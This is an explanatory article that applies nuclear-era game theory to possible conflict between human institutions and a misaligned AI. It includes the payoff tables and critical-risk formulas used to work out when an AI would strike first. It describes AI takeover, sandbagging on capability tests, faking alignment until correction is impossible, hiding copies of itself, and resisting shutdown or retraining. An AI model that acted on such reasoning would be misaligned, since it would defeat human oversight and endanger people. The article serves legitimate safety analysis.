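# First-strike incentives and crisis stability between human institutions and an AI that can hide

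## What does crisis stability mean between people and an AI?

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side does better by attacking first, even in a tense confrontation. Strategists developed the idea in the 1950s for the United States and the Soviet Union, when each had reason to fear a surprise attack by the other's bombers. Some researchers now apply the same reasoning to human institutions and an artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with theirs and which can hide its abilities or plans. They worry that such an AI might attack people because it expected them to shut it down, and that people might shut it down because they expected an attack.

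No confrontation of this kind has occurred. AI models broke into outside computer systems during security tests in 2026, but they did so while pursuing tasks people had set them, not while struggling with people over who was in charge. The case for worrying rests mostly on game theory and analogies with rival states, plus some laboratory experiments on current models.

### The householder and the burglar

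The standard picture comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, whether two rational players might fight only because they feared each other (Schelling, 1958). The version reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot before the burglar does, and the burglar can see that too.

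Schelling argued that the men's fears about each other's fears add nothing if each knows how likely the other is to shoot out of sheer preference. If that likelihood is high enough to make one of them fire in self-defence, both fire. Otherwise both hold off, and each knows that the other will. Their fears do feed each other when the men are nervous instead of calculating, or when they depend on a fallible alarm. A radar crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given quality of radar, guarding harder against the first mistake produces more of the second. A side that grows more afraid therefore becomes more likely to attack by accident, which gives its rival more reason to fear it.

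Crisis stability depends heavily on how large an advantage striking first gives. RAND's 1954 study *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* examined this for Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, and warned that "a vulnerable SAC is an urgent invitation". It assumed that the Soviet Union, unless desperate or bungling, would attack only if it was confident of destroying most of SAC, and it calculated that a fairly modest number of intercontinental missiles would soon give the Soviets that confidence.

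The remedy was second-strike capability, the ability to respond effectively after absorbing a first strike. RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases* warned that unprotected missiles at fixed sites abroad would not supply it, because they would probably not survive a well-coordinated surprise attack. Missiles on a submarine at sea would probably survive one. Econlib's short biography *Thomas Schelling* quotes Schelling's comparison with a duel, in which neither duellist would gain by shooting first if both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim. On this view, protecting the weapons comes first, and the safety of the people follows from protecting them.

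A first strike can be preemptive or preventive, depending on its motive. An attacker strikes preemptively because it believes the other side is about to attack, as when a commander launches because the radar seems to show bombers on their way. An attacker strikes preventively, at an earlier stage, because it expects to be weaker later. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring weapons that would shift the balance of power. Either motive could arise on either side of a conflict with an AI. Developers might delete a system because it seemed about to do harm, or because next year's version would be too strong to delete.

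### Who the parties are, and what counts as a strike

The fullest attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026). The paper treats the conflict as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", much as theorists of war treat a whole state as one player.

On the human side, the first mover is usually a company. An AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may copy, modify or destroy it at will. If the system resisted by manipulating users or trying to escape, governments would almost certainly step in on the owner's side. An AI that wanted to be safe from its owner would therefore have to account for everyone who might help the owner. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company gains from replacing a faulty system, while the risk of retaliation falls mostly on other people.

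Treating humanity as one player hides other divisions too. Foreign governments have reasons of their own to attack an AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers whether one nuclear power might strike another's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. It adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In such a strike, an AI running in those data centres would be under attack whatever its intentions. Company boards and governments also look more like committees than like a lone householder. Schelling noted that when a group decides by vote, and its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate, the chance that a majority will favour attack rises gradually as the threat seems to grow. That brings back the spiral that two calculating individuals would escape.

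It is harder to say how many players are on the AI side. Goldstein says that side could be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents acting together, or different AIs united by some agreement. He thinks the structure of the game will matter more than the structure of the players. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies with identical goals would in effect be a single decision-maker if they could coordinate.

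That proviso matters a lot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, prefers to count every running copy as a separate AI, because people can monitor messages between copies, and because a copy might want power for itself and not for the other copies. If an attack takes a thousand copies, people have some chance of noticing it while the copies arrange it. On the other hand, copies of one system are likely to share its faults, so if one would join an attack, the others probably would too.

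A first strike by an AI is an attempt to disempower or kill people. A first strike by people means shutting down, retraining, deleting or replacing the AI before it has attacked. A nuclear launch is an act of war whichever side orders it, but people shut down and replace AI models as routine business, even when they don't fear them. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. An AI with long-range goals of its own would therefore be in danger of being struck before any crisis began, and a promise that people bear it no ill will would not remove that danger.

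Salib and Goldstein also assume that each side would try to disable the other permanently. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from a much broader coalition, and people who disabled an AI only temporarily could expect it to return better prepared. They concede in a footnote that one could challenge this assumption by doubting whether either side could threaten a devastating second strike. That doubt is serious for the whole analogy with nuclear rivals, because a deleted AI cannot respond unless copies of it survive somewhere out of reach, and people who have lost control of their power grids and armies may have little left to respond with. Nuclear rivals spent years and a great deal of money building forces that could survive an attack, but nobody has built the equivalent for a conflict between people and an AI.

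### Misalignment, takeover and concealment

An AI's goals can conflict with people's if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour rather than writing its goals in directly, so the result can differ from what they had in mind. In one well-known case, which Salib and Goldstein retell, an AI learning a boat-racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It ended up circling in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In another, an AI learned to gather apples in a world full of monsters, where picking up shields was useful. When researchers moved it to a world with no monsters, it kept collecting shields.

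The danger starts with AI systems that can make long plans, because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal and controls more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The extreme case is takeover, in which AI seizes effectively all power from people, whether or not it kills them. This doesn't require the AI to hate people or be conscious. Here, an AI "wants" something only in the sense that its planning selects actions that bring it about.

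An AI might hide three different things from people:

- **Capability.** It might fail a test of hacking skill on purpose, so that its developers underrate it.
- **Intention.** It might behave as its developers wish for as long as they are able to correct it, while planning to do otherwise later.
- **Location and existence.** It might copy itself to a computer where nobody thinks to look.

Nuclear states have practised or feared the same kinds of concealment, including secret weapons programmes, surprise attacks planned behind a show of peace, and hidden submarines. The comparison suggests that concealment need not make a crisis worse. Strategists dreaded hidden plans of attack but welcomed hidden submarines, which they saw as guaranteeing a second strike.

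Concealment is also different from ignorance. Goldstein lists reasons why people would struggle to judge an AI's strength even if it hid nothing. People can't convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a conflict. Systems can behave in new settings in ways that never appeared in testing. And people and AIs have no earlier wars to learn from, whereas human adversaries have often fought before. An AI could be as uncertain as its developers about what would happen in a conflict.

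### Which AIs the question is about

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. People can reliably control low-power systems however far the two sides' interests diverge. If one misbehaves, its owner turns it off, so there is no contest to analyse. High-power systems could reliably overwhelm humanity if they chose to, so they would face no risk in attacking. Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on ant-hills, where he says models of conflict don't apply because the stronger side's losses from fighting shrink towards zero as the gap in power widens. Ordinary strategic reasoning applies to the systems in between, which have some chance of escaping or ending human control and some chance of being destroyed in the attempt.

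The two authors place today's systems in the low range, and their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI could switch off instantly. That example is dated, and their article also mentions Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. The classification can still hold, because it depends on control and not on skill. A very capable system counts as low-power as long as its owner can be sure of turning it off. An AI's place on the scale therefore depends partly on the security measures around it. People could also misclassify an AI that hid its capability, because it would still look like a low-power system after it had stopped being one.

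Salib and Goldstein describe the middle range as wide, covering roughly human-level ability with large error bars in both directions. They argue that even some superintelligent systems would fall within it, because such systems might still gain from trading with people. One common objection is that "human level" is a narrow band that AI will pass through quickly, and that AI beyond it will resemble a hurricane or an asteroid, which people cannot deter or bargain with, more than a rival state.

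The objection seems right for an AI of that kind. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) assumes that an AI which tries to seize control always succeeds, with some one-off loss. In this model, a far-sighted AI with no built-in aversion to harming people has a strong incentive to attack even if the chance of shutdown is only 1% in each time step.

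Carlsmith replies, in effect, that the assumption of certain success is doing most of the work. His framework starts with what an AI needs before it would seek power at all. It has to make plans and act on them, and its search through possible plans has to include rebellion. It also has to care about results far enough ahead for power to be of use: a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little reason to spend them seizing computers. Even then, seizing power has to be a better bet than the best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith breaks that comparison down into the chance of success and four attitudes:

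| Carlsmith's term | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | How good the best peaceful option is for the AI |
| Ambition | How much the AI values the power it would gain |
| Inhibition | How much it objects to what it would have to do on the way |
| Failure aversion | How much it wants to avoid trying and failing |

He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and thinks her chances are about even. Success would bring her $10 million and a life on the run, and failure might bring the police. Whether she tries it depends on how much she likes her job, what the money would be worth to her in hiding, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she dreads getting caught. If success were certain, and she had so many ways of doing it that one was bound to suit her conscience, nearly all of these considerations would drop out, and she would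 need only a slight preference for having the money. An AI is in this second situation if it has what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world. An AI without one has real trade-offs to make, as the employee did originally.

This narrows the hurricane objection without fully answering it. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, after very rapid progress, the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage. But he expects many somewhat weaker AIs to exist by then, some of them working on security and monitoring. Those AIs might join a revolt or start their own, though, and he thinks a world in which several AIs together could overpower people is much harder to avoid than one in which a single AI could. Nobody has good evidence about how long the middle range will last. Crisis stability will have little chance to matter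 if it lasts only weeks, but if it lasts years, a great deal may depend on the choices of AIs that could lose a fight.

The employee's problem is still simpler than the AI's in one respect, because the value of her job doesn't depend on what she may be thinking about the payment system. An AI's best peaceful option is worth something only if people leave the AI running, which depends partly on what they expect it to do to them.

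## When does striking first beat waiting?

Schelling put this kind of mutual dependence into numbers in 1958. He imagined two players who each choose whether to attack, and he gave every combination of choices a value. Peace is worth 1 to each player, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A player who attacks by surprise gets h, and its victim gets −h. In his main example h is 0.5, which gives these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

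| | Second player attacks | Second player holds off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First player attacks** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **First player holds off** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

In the table, peace is better for both players than even a successful surprise attack, so neither has a reason to attack a rival it trusts not to attack. But the rival might attack anyway. Schelling gave each player some probability, P, of attacking when it ought to hold off, without specifying the cause. The player might be irrational, might attack by accident, or might prefer war, in which case the table has its payoffs wrong.

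Suppose the first player knows that the second intends to hold off but will attack anyway with probability P. If the first player holds off too, it gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P. If it attacks, it gets h with probability 1 − P and 0 with probability P. Holding off is therefore better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h

The right-hand side equals h − Ph, so Ph drops out and the condition becomes P < 1 − h. If h is 0.5, peace holds as long as each player's chance of an unprovoked attack is below 50%. If h were 0.9, so that a successful surprise attack was worth nearly as much as peace, a chance just over 10% would end the peace.

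This condition is hard for people and an AI to meet. The chance of an unprovoked human strike has to include the chance of routine replacement, which may be close to certain within a few years. If replacement is as bad for the AI as any other strike, the condition fails even if no one is frightened yet.

### Why calculated fear stops growing

Schelling reworked this table to show that the fears of calculating players don't multiply. With a 20% chance of a mistaken attack on each side, planning to hold off is worth 0.64 to each player, down from 1, but attacking is worth only 0.4. Both therefore still plan to hold off, and since each can work out that the other will, the risk stays at 20% a side.

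If one player's chance of a mistaken attack rises to 80% while the other's stays at 20%, the steadier player expects −0.14 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The erratic player would have waited, because its rival's 20% is well under the limit, but it expects the attack and so attacks too. The probabilities of attack either stay at their starting values or jump to 100%.

Schelling got the same answer when he let the players move in turn, with each turn representing one more round of "he thinks I think". The player with the last turn has no later strike to fear, so it holds off unless it makes a mistake. Its rival can predict this one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each turn before that, back to the first.

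In both versions, a player that would prefer to avoid conflict can still have reason to strike first. For example, an AI with this preference would attack if it thought the chance of an unprovoked shutdown was above the limit.

A footnote in Schelling's chapter describes a case in which one player has a 60% chance of attacking by mistake and the other, steadier player has a 20% chance. The steadier player would do better by attacking, its rival knows this, and both end up with 0. If the steadier player were visibly unable to attack by surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking. Both would then hold off, and the steadier player would expect 0.08 instead of 0. So the more threatened side can benefit from giving up its means of surprise, if the other side can see that it has.

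This analysis requires each player to know both probabilities. Schelling deliberately assumed that both players knew them, because otherwise he would have had to specify each player's guesses about the other's guesses, and so on without end. People facing an AI that conceals its intentions would lack that knowledge.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

Two years later Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, took a simpler approach in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He looked at one side's decision at a time and compared striking with waiting. His examples were the United States and the Soviet Union, but the method applies directly to an AI.

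Let C be the value to the AI of continued coexistence, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. Let q be the probability it gives to a human strike if it waits. An AI "fears" a strike here only in the sense that its q is high. Waiting brings C with probability 1 − q and S with probability q, while striking brings F. The AI is indifferent between the two when

(1 − q)C + qS = F

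Solving for q gives

q = (C − F) / (C − S)

Ellsberg called this value the critical risk. If q is above it, striking beats waiting. The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up by attacking people who would have left it alone, and the bottom is what it loses if it waits and they strike. When the critical risk is close to 1, the AI waits unless it is almost sure a strike is coming, but when the critical risk is close to 0, an ambiguous sign may be enough to make it strike.

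Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0, coexistence at C = 60 and being struck first at S = 0. If it has a 30% chance of taking over when it tries, attacking is worth F = 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the critical risk is (60 − 30) / (60 − 0) = 0.5. If the AI puts the chance of a human strike at 20%, waiting is worth 48, so it waits. At 70%, waiting is worth only 18, so it attacks even though it will probably lose. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them in a real system.

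The scale has an exact meaning, though. Ellsberg used what economists call von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers that record how a decision-maker chooses between gambles. An AI that values coexistence at 60 would give it up for a 65% chance of takeover but not for a 55% chance. The critical risk therefore falls quickly as the AI's prospects improve:

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | F | Critical risk |
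| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 60 | 0 |

Above 60%, this AI would attack even if it were certain that people would never touch it.

Ellsberg's calculation uses the same F whatever the other side is doing. In Schelling's table, however, an attacker gets 0.5 against a peaceful rival and 0 against one who is also attacking. Putting Schelling's payoffs for peace, surprise and being surprised into Ellsberg's formula gives a limit of one third, while Schelling's own condition gives one half. Schelling's limit is higher because his attacker may run into an attack already on its way, a danger that Ellsberg's attacker escapes by moving first.

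For an AI, the truth probably lies between the two. People who are about to shut a system down may already have cut its network access or put their security staff on alert. Suppose this would reduce the AI's chance of takeover from 30% to 10%. Striking is then worth 30 if people were going to leave the AI alone and 10 if they were already moving to shut it down, so the AI becomes indifferent at q = 0.75 instead of 0.5. The simple formula therefore overstates how readily such an AI would strike. It is more accurate if the AI can act well before people start preparing.

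Ellsberg mainly used the critical risk to identify measures that help in one way and hurt in another. He considered a proposal to put American missiles at unprotected fixed sites in Europe. The Soviets would have more forces to destroy in a first strike, but the new missiles would be easy to destroy, so the Soviet F would fall only slightly. The missiles would also make an American first strike much more damaging, which would sharply lower the Soviet S. The Soviet critical risk would therefore fall. The Soviet q might also rise, because the Soviets would see that the Americans had more to gain from striking first. Submarines and other protected weapons avoided this problem because they lowered the Soviet F without making an American first strike much stronger. If F fell as low as S, the Soviets would prefer to wait even if they were certain of an attack.

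People can apply the same formula to themselves. Suppose they value living alongside a useful AI at 60, shutting it down first at 55, since they lose only its services, and suffering its attack at 0. Their critical risk is 5/60, or about 8%. People with these values would shut the AI down on a much weaker suspicion than the AI in the example would need to strike first. An AI that knew this might put q above 0.5 without believing that anyone was hostile to it. Ellsberg thought the two sides' fears would interact most strongly when both critical risks were low. A low critical risk seems hard to avoid on the human side, because shutting down a single system usually does people much less harm than losing to it.

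### An AI that would attack without fear

So far, attacking has been worth less to the AI than peace. Ellsberg warned that nobody could take this for granted even between nuclear powers, and Salib and Goldstein argue that between people and AIs it would be false by default. They give the two sides a choice between attacking and "ignoring", which means getting on with their own goals. The payoffs are as follows, with the AIs' listed first:

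| | People attack | People ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving people alone. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving people alone. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have gotten 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

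In Ellsberg's terms, C, the AI's payoff when both sides hold back, is 3,000, and F, its payoff for attacking people who hold back, is 5,000. The critical risk is negative, so waiting isn't worthwhile however low q, the probability of being attacked, is. The AI gains 2,000 by attacking if it is certain of being left alone, but only 1,000 if it is certain of being attacked. Persuading it that people mean no harm would therefore make an attack more attractive. Preventing one requires changing the payoffs, which Salib and Goldstein propose to do by giving AIs legal rights.

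Whether people and AIs would be in this position depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein derive theirs from four assumptions: a winner can use resources that the loser would have consumed, attacks destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures. But the four assumptions don't settle the most important comparison, which is whether attacking a peaceful opponent (5,000) is better than mutual peace (3,000). An attack could bring in new resources and favour the attacker, yet still leave it worse off than peace would.

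The two authors acknowledge that other games are possible. They chose this one because it fits many conflicts, including those between people, and because it is the hardest kind to resolve. The second reason makes the game a good test for a proposed remedy, but it is not evidence that the payoffs are right.

Whether attacking beats peace depends heavily on the chance of success. Divided by fifty, the AIs' payoffs closely match those in the earlier example, with 60 for peace, 100 for a one-sided attack and 0 for being attacked. But the 5,000 for a one-sided attack is already supposed to account for the downsides of attacking, including the risk of a counterattack, whereas the AI in the example has only a 30% chance of winning the 100. Salib and Goldstein are writing about moderately powerful AIs, for which all-out conflict is risky by their definition. If such an AI had a 30% chance of winning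 a prize of 5,000, attacking would be worth 1,500, half the 3,000 it would get from peace.

Schelling had noticed the same switch. If winning a war is worth more than peace, both of his players attack, regardless of what each expects the other to do. But if a surprise attack succeeds only some of the time, its average value may fall below that of peace, and restraint becomes possible again. In his units, where peace is worth 1, the takeover in the example is worth about 1.67, and a 30% chance of it is worth 0.5, the figure in his original table.

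When players prefer peace to attacking, but prefer attacking to being attacked, they are in an assurance game, or stag hunt. The second name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual attack, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect each other to do.

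*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) applies this game to relations between people and AI, drawing on a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It argues that the good outcome is possible but that neither side currently has much reason to expect it, because even developers cannot read an AI's goals, AIs have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare, and an AI has no recourse if people break their word to it.

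Saklakov's model is an extreme case of attack from fear, although its conclusion sounds as bleak as that of the prisoner's dilemma. The AI in the model earns the same reward at each time step before and after it takes over, so a takeover brings only safety from shutdown. If there is no chance of shutdown, the AI loses by attacking. If the chance is 1% per step, and the AI values a reward one step away at 99% of the same reward now, it expects about 50 steps' worth of reward from waiting and 99 from attacking, minus whatever it loses in the conflict. It would therefore give up to about 49 steps' worth of reward for safety. If it valued the next step's reward at only 90%, it would give up less than four steps' worth, even with a 10% chance of shutdown per step. If it valued that reward at 50%, it would not attack at all.

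Saklakov concludes that peace can last only if the AI would lose by attacking. But that depends on how likely people are to shut it down, which he treats as fixed. If people could credibly lower that likelihood, an AI that now has reason to attack might no longer have one.

An AI's chance of success and the attitudes that Carlsmith lists determine which game it is in. A very ambitious AI might value coexistence at 5 out of 100, so even a 6% chance of takeover would be worth trying. An AI that wants to keep running and finish a limited task might value coexistence at 95. A strong enough inhibition about harming people would lower F so far that the AI would never attack.

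The AI's satisfaction depends on what kind of peace people offer. Salib and Goldstein value mutual restraint at 3,000, assuming that people leave the AI free to pursue its own goals. But they argue that no company would willingly allow this, because a company owns all its AI's time and wants all the value the AI produces. Peace without that freedom could be worth much less to the AI. If it were worth under 30 on the example's scale, the AI would attack with only a 30% chance of success, even if it did not fear being attacked.

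Moderately powerful AIs have uncertain odds of winning, which suggests that they would often be in the assurance game, but this is less likely if peace offers them little. Salib and Goldstein's matrix seems right for an AI that is strong or has little to lose. An AI with poor odds and a tolerable life under human control would base its choice largely on what it expects people to do, and this is the case where crisis stability is useful.

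### Does an AI weigh outcomes consistently?

Every calculation above assumes that the AI has stable values and weights them by probability. If it values coexistence at 60, it should refuse a gamble with a 55% chance of takeover, and still refuse when someone describes it as having a 45% chance of failure. If its answer changes with the wording, it has no single C to put into the formula.

People often fail this sort of test, and they may fail it worst in a crisis. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), RAND analyst Paul Davis examined how a national leader might come to order a nuclear first strike. He wrote short scenarios ending in that decision, compared them with research on errors in human reasoning, and classified the paths that led to it. Most involved desperation and fatalism. A leader might decide that total war was inevitable,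 or that striking first offered the only chance of survival, however small.

Davis expected leaders in that state to swing between best and worst cases rather than average them as an analyst would. They might treat a small probability as zero, or exaggerate the merits of one option and the faults of the others to make the choice easier. He also thought that political leaders were seldom awed by technical calculations and often sought a range of advice, which would restrain some of them. The study is speculative, as Davis acknowledged, because nobody can test a model of decisions that no leader has ever made. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that even the human side would follow a formula.

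An AI need not share these habits. It has no adrenaline, and it may be able to calculate whether striking or waiting serves its goals better. Salib and Goldstein expect commercial pressure to make AIs steadily better at pursuing goals, because long tasks require it. A system that kept making choices at odds with its own goals would be bad at such tasks, so a system that is good at them may also be somewhat consistent in its choices.

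An AI may not be perfectly consistent, however. Saklakov points out that calculating the best plan in a complicated and partly hidden world can be too hard for any practical computer, and he warns that people may therefore be unable to verify an AI's incentives. The AI would face the same difficulty. It would have to rely on rough estimates and rules of thumb, as generals do, and its rules of thumb might fail in ways nobody has seen before.

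Evidence from AI models is limited. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests them on safety dilemmas based on standard games from game theory. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons by treaty and racing ahead, with payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to race ahead, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the treaty. Both models received the same description, so at least one wasn't simply picking the option with the highest payoff for the minister. It may have given weight to other people's interests or followed a habit from training. Newer models have since replaced both, and neither was deciding about its own survival. One pair of answers also can't show whether either model would choose the same way if someone reworded the question.

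The kind of inconsistency would matter as much as the amount. Schelling's finding that fear doesn't feed on itself applies to players who pick the better option every time. He doubted that a rational person, taking a second look at the burglar, would respond by "changing the adjustment on his roulette wheel" and becoming slightly more likely to shoot. A language model may do something very similar, because it normally picks its words partly at random from a range of likely ones. The same model can act differently in the same situation, and a more threatening situation can shift the odds. Such an AI would have no sharp critical risk, and its chance of attacking would rise gradually with its estimate of q. People who noticed would become more likely to shut it down, which would raise q again, as happens between the nervous householder and burglar.

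Ellsberg described his scheme as "at most" a machine for asking useful questions, and listed ways that deterrence could fail even when waiting had the higher expected payoff. The estimates might be wrong, the payoffs might change, the other side might act on impulse, or a subordinate might act without orders. He thought each of these was less likely to end in war when waiting was better than striking by a wide margin. In the example, the margin is 24 when q is 0.1 and 6 when q is 0.4. A perfectly consistent AI would wait in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous if the AI is erratic or people have slightly misjudged its values.

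## Does time favour an AI that waits?

The calculations so far compare striking with waiting at a single moment, but the odds of winning a conflict change over months or years. AI systems keep getting more capable, so it seems natural to expect a misaligned AI to stay quiet until it is strong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes a "turn", a sudden change in behaviour when an AI concludes that it has enough power to pursue its real aims despite human resistance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar warning.

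On this view, people have a reason to hurry and the AI has a reason to wait. Political scientists have explained why a side that expects to grow weaker may attack early, and their theory mostly supports the claim about people. The claim about the AI is less well supported, because people may retrain or replace any particular AI before it is ready.

### The bargaining model of war

War destroys things both sides want, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. They could agree beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that essentially two things can prevent such an agreement. One is private information about strength or resolve, which can leave the two sides disagreeing about who would win. The other is a commitment problem,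 in which a deal would benefit both sides but one has no reason to trust the other to keep it.

In the simplest version of the model, two sides compete for a prize worth 1, and the winner of a war takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. Suppose the prize is control of resources such as computers and power stations, war destroys a tenth of it, and people have a 0.9 chance of beating the AIs. War is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to people and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the AIs. These add up to 0.9, so a deal that avoids war leaves an extra 0.1 to share. Any division that gives people between 0.81 and 0.91 is better for both sides than fighting.

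Now suppose the human chance of winning will fall to 0.1 in the next period. The AIs will then be able to get 0.81 by fighting, so they will accept nothing less, and people will have at most 0.19. The most the AIs can offer in return is the whole prize until then. Peace therefore gives people at most 1 now and 0.19 later, an average of 0.595 per period. People do better by attacking now, which gives them an expected 0.81 in each period because the winner keeps the prize.

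If both sides could fix a permanent split of 0.85 for people and 0.15 for the AIs, each would get more than it expects from war. The AIs would gain by promising that split today, but they will have no reason to honour it once they can take 0.81.

The fall in strength need not be nearly so dramatic. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in what one side can secure by fighting, from one period to the next, is larger than the surplus that peace would save. If the two sides care about the distant future almost as much as the present, and war destroys a share d of the prize, a shift of Δ in the chance of winning defeats every deal when

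Δ(1 − d) > d

If a tenth is destroyed, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. In the two-period example the fall must be larger, to below about 0.58, because people have less future to lose.

A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect within a single crisis. Suppose each side would win 60% of the time if it attacked first. Attacking is then worth 0.54 to each side, and no division of the prize can give both that much. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

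Fearon points out that the weakening side in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. The problem doesn't depend on suspicion, because both sides know each other's motives perfectly. People might therefore have reason to attack AIs even if they never expected the AIs to attack them, provided they thought the AIs would eventually be able to dictate terms.

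Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russian military power, which would let Russia press harder in the Balkans even if it never invaded anyone. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

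### How well the model fits people and AI

Goldstein expects unusually large shifts in power between people and AI, for three reasons. Developers can make systems more capable in fairly predictable ways by using more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow. AIs also increasingly help to improve AI, so each advance could speed up the next. He argues that quick shifts are especially dangerous because they leave the weakening side little time to build up its strength or reach an understanding with its rival.

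Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts between states as "exceedingly rare". Goldstein's historical examples of sudden shifts are narrower, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme. If AI produced a broad and rapid shift, states' experience would be a poor guide to how often such shifts end in war.

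Some deals would themselves also shift power. Goldstein's examples are deals over an AI's right to improve itself and over the existence of an off-switch. He thinks compromise on both would be very difficult, since even limited self-improvement would make the AI somewhat more powerful. But limited gains may be manageable. Fearon found that two states can trade strategic territory without fighting if they can hand it over in pieces small enough that each barely changes each side's odds of winning a war. In Powell's version, fighting is certain only if a single concession moves those odds by at least d/(1 − d), which is again about 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth of what is at stake. People could stay below that threshold by increasing an AI's computing power a little at a time. An off-switch looks harder to divide, because it either works or it doesn't.

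The model fits less well when it comes to what people would gain by winning. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, criticise the standard account for not specifying how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example above, people who win keep the prize in both periods. But deleting an AI doesn't erase the knowledge of how to build one, and a competitor may finish a similar system a few months later. If deletion protected people for only one period, and they then faced an equally strong newcomer, attacking would be worth at most 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.00 over the two periods, compared with 1.19 for peace. Under the model, then, people have a strong reason to halt the development of dangerous AI everywhere, if they can, but a much weaker reason to strike a single system.

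People could also have a reason to strike an AI they could contain. Powell describes a case in which deterring a rival forever costs more than fighting it once. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of staying ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Constant surveillance of a misaligned AI could be similarly expensive, though nobody knows how the costs would compare.

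Waiting is still risky for the AIs. They can make the same forecast as people, and Goldstein notes that a rising power may strike first because it expects its rival to try to stop its rise. In Ellsberg's terms, predictable growth in AI power raises q, the probability of a human strike. Fearon points out that a rising side can sometimes reduce this danger by limiting its own strength, but people would have to be able to see that an AI had done so.

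### Why one AI may be running out of time

Treating "AI" as one rising power groups together systems that may have nothing in common except how people built them. A company usually trains next year's model separately instead of developing it from this year's, and the old model may never run again.

Suppose an AI has picked up an odd goal that its developers never intended, and behaves well in training only to get through it. Further training may replace that goal with another. The developers might see no difference between two meaningless goals, but by the standards of the first, everything would be lost. Even if the goal survives training, the company may drop the model because a competitor has released a better one or the board has changed its strategy. A different AI might also seize power first. An AI in this position would have to weigh a poor chance of takeover now against the possibility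 of never getting another chance.

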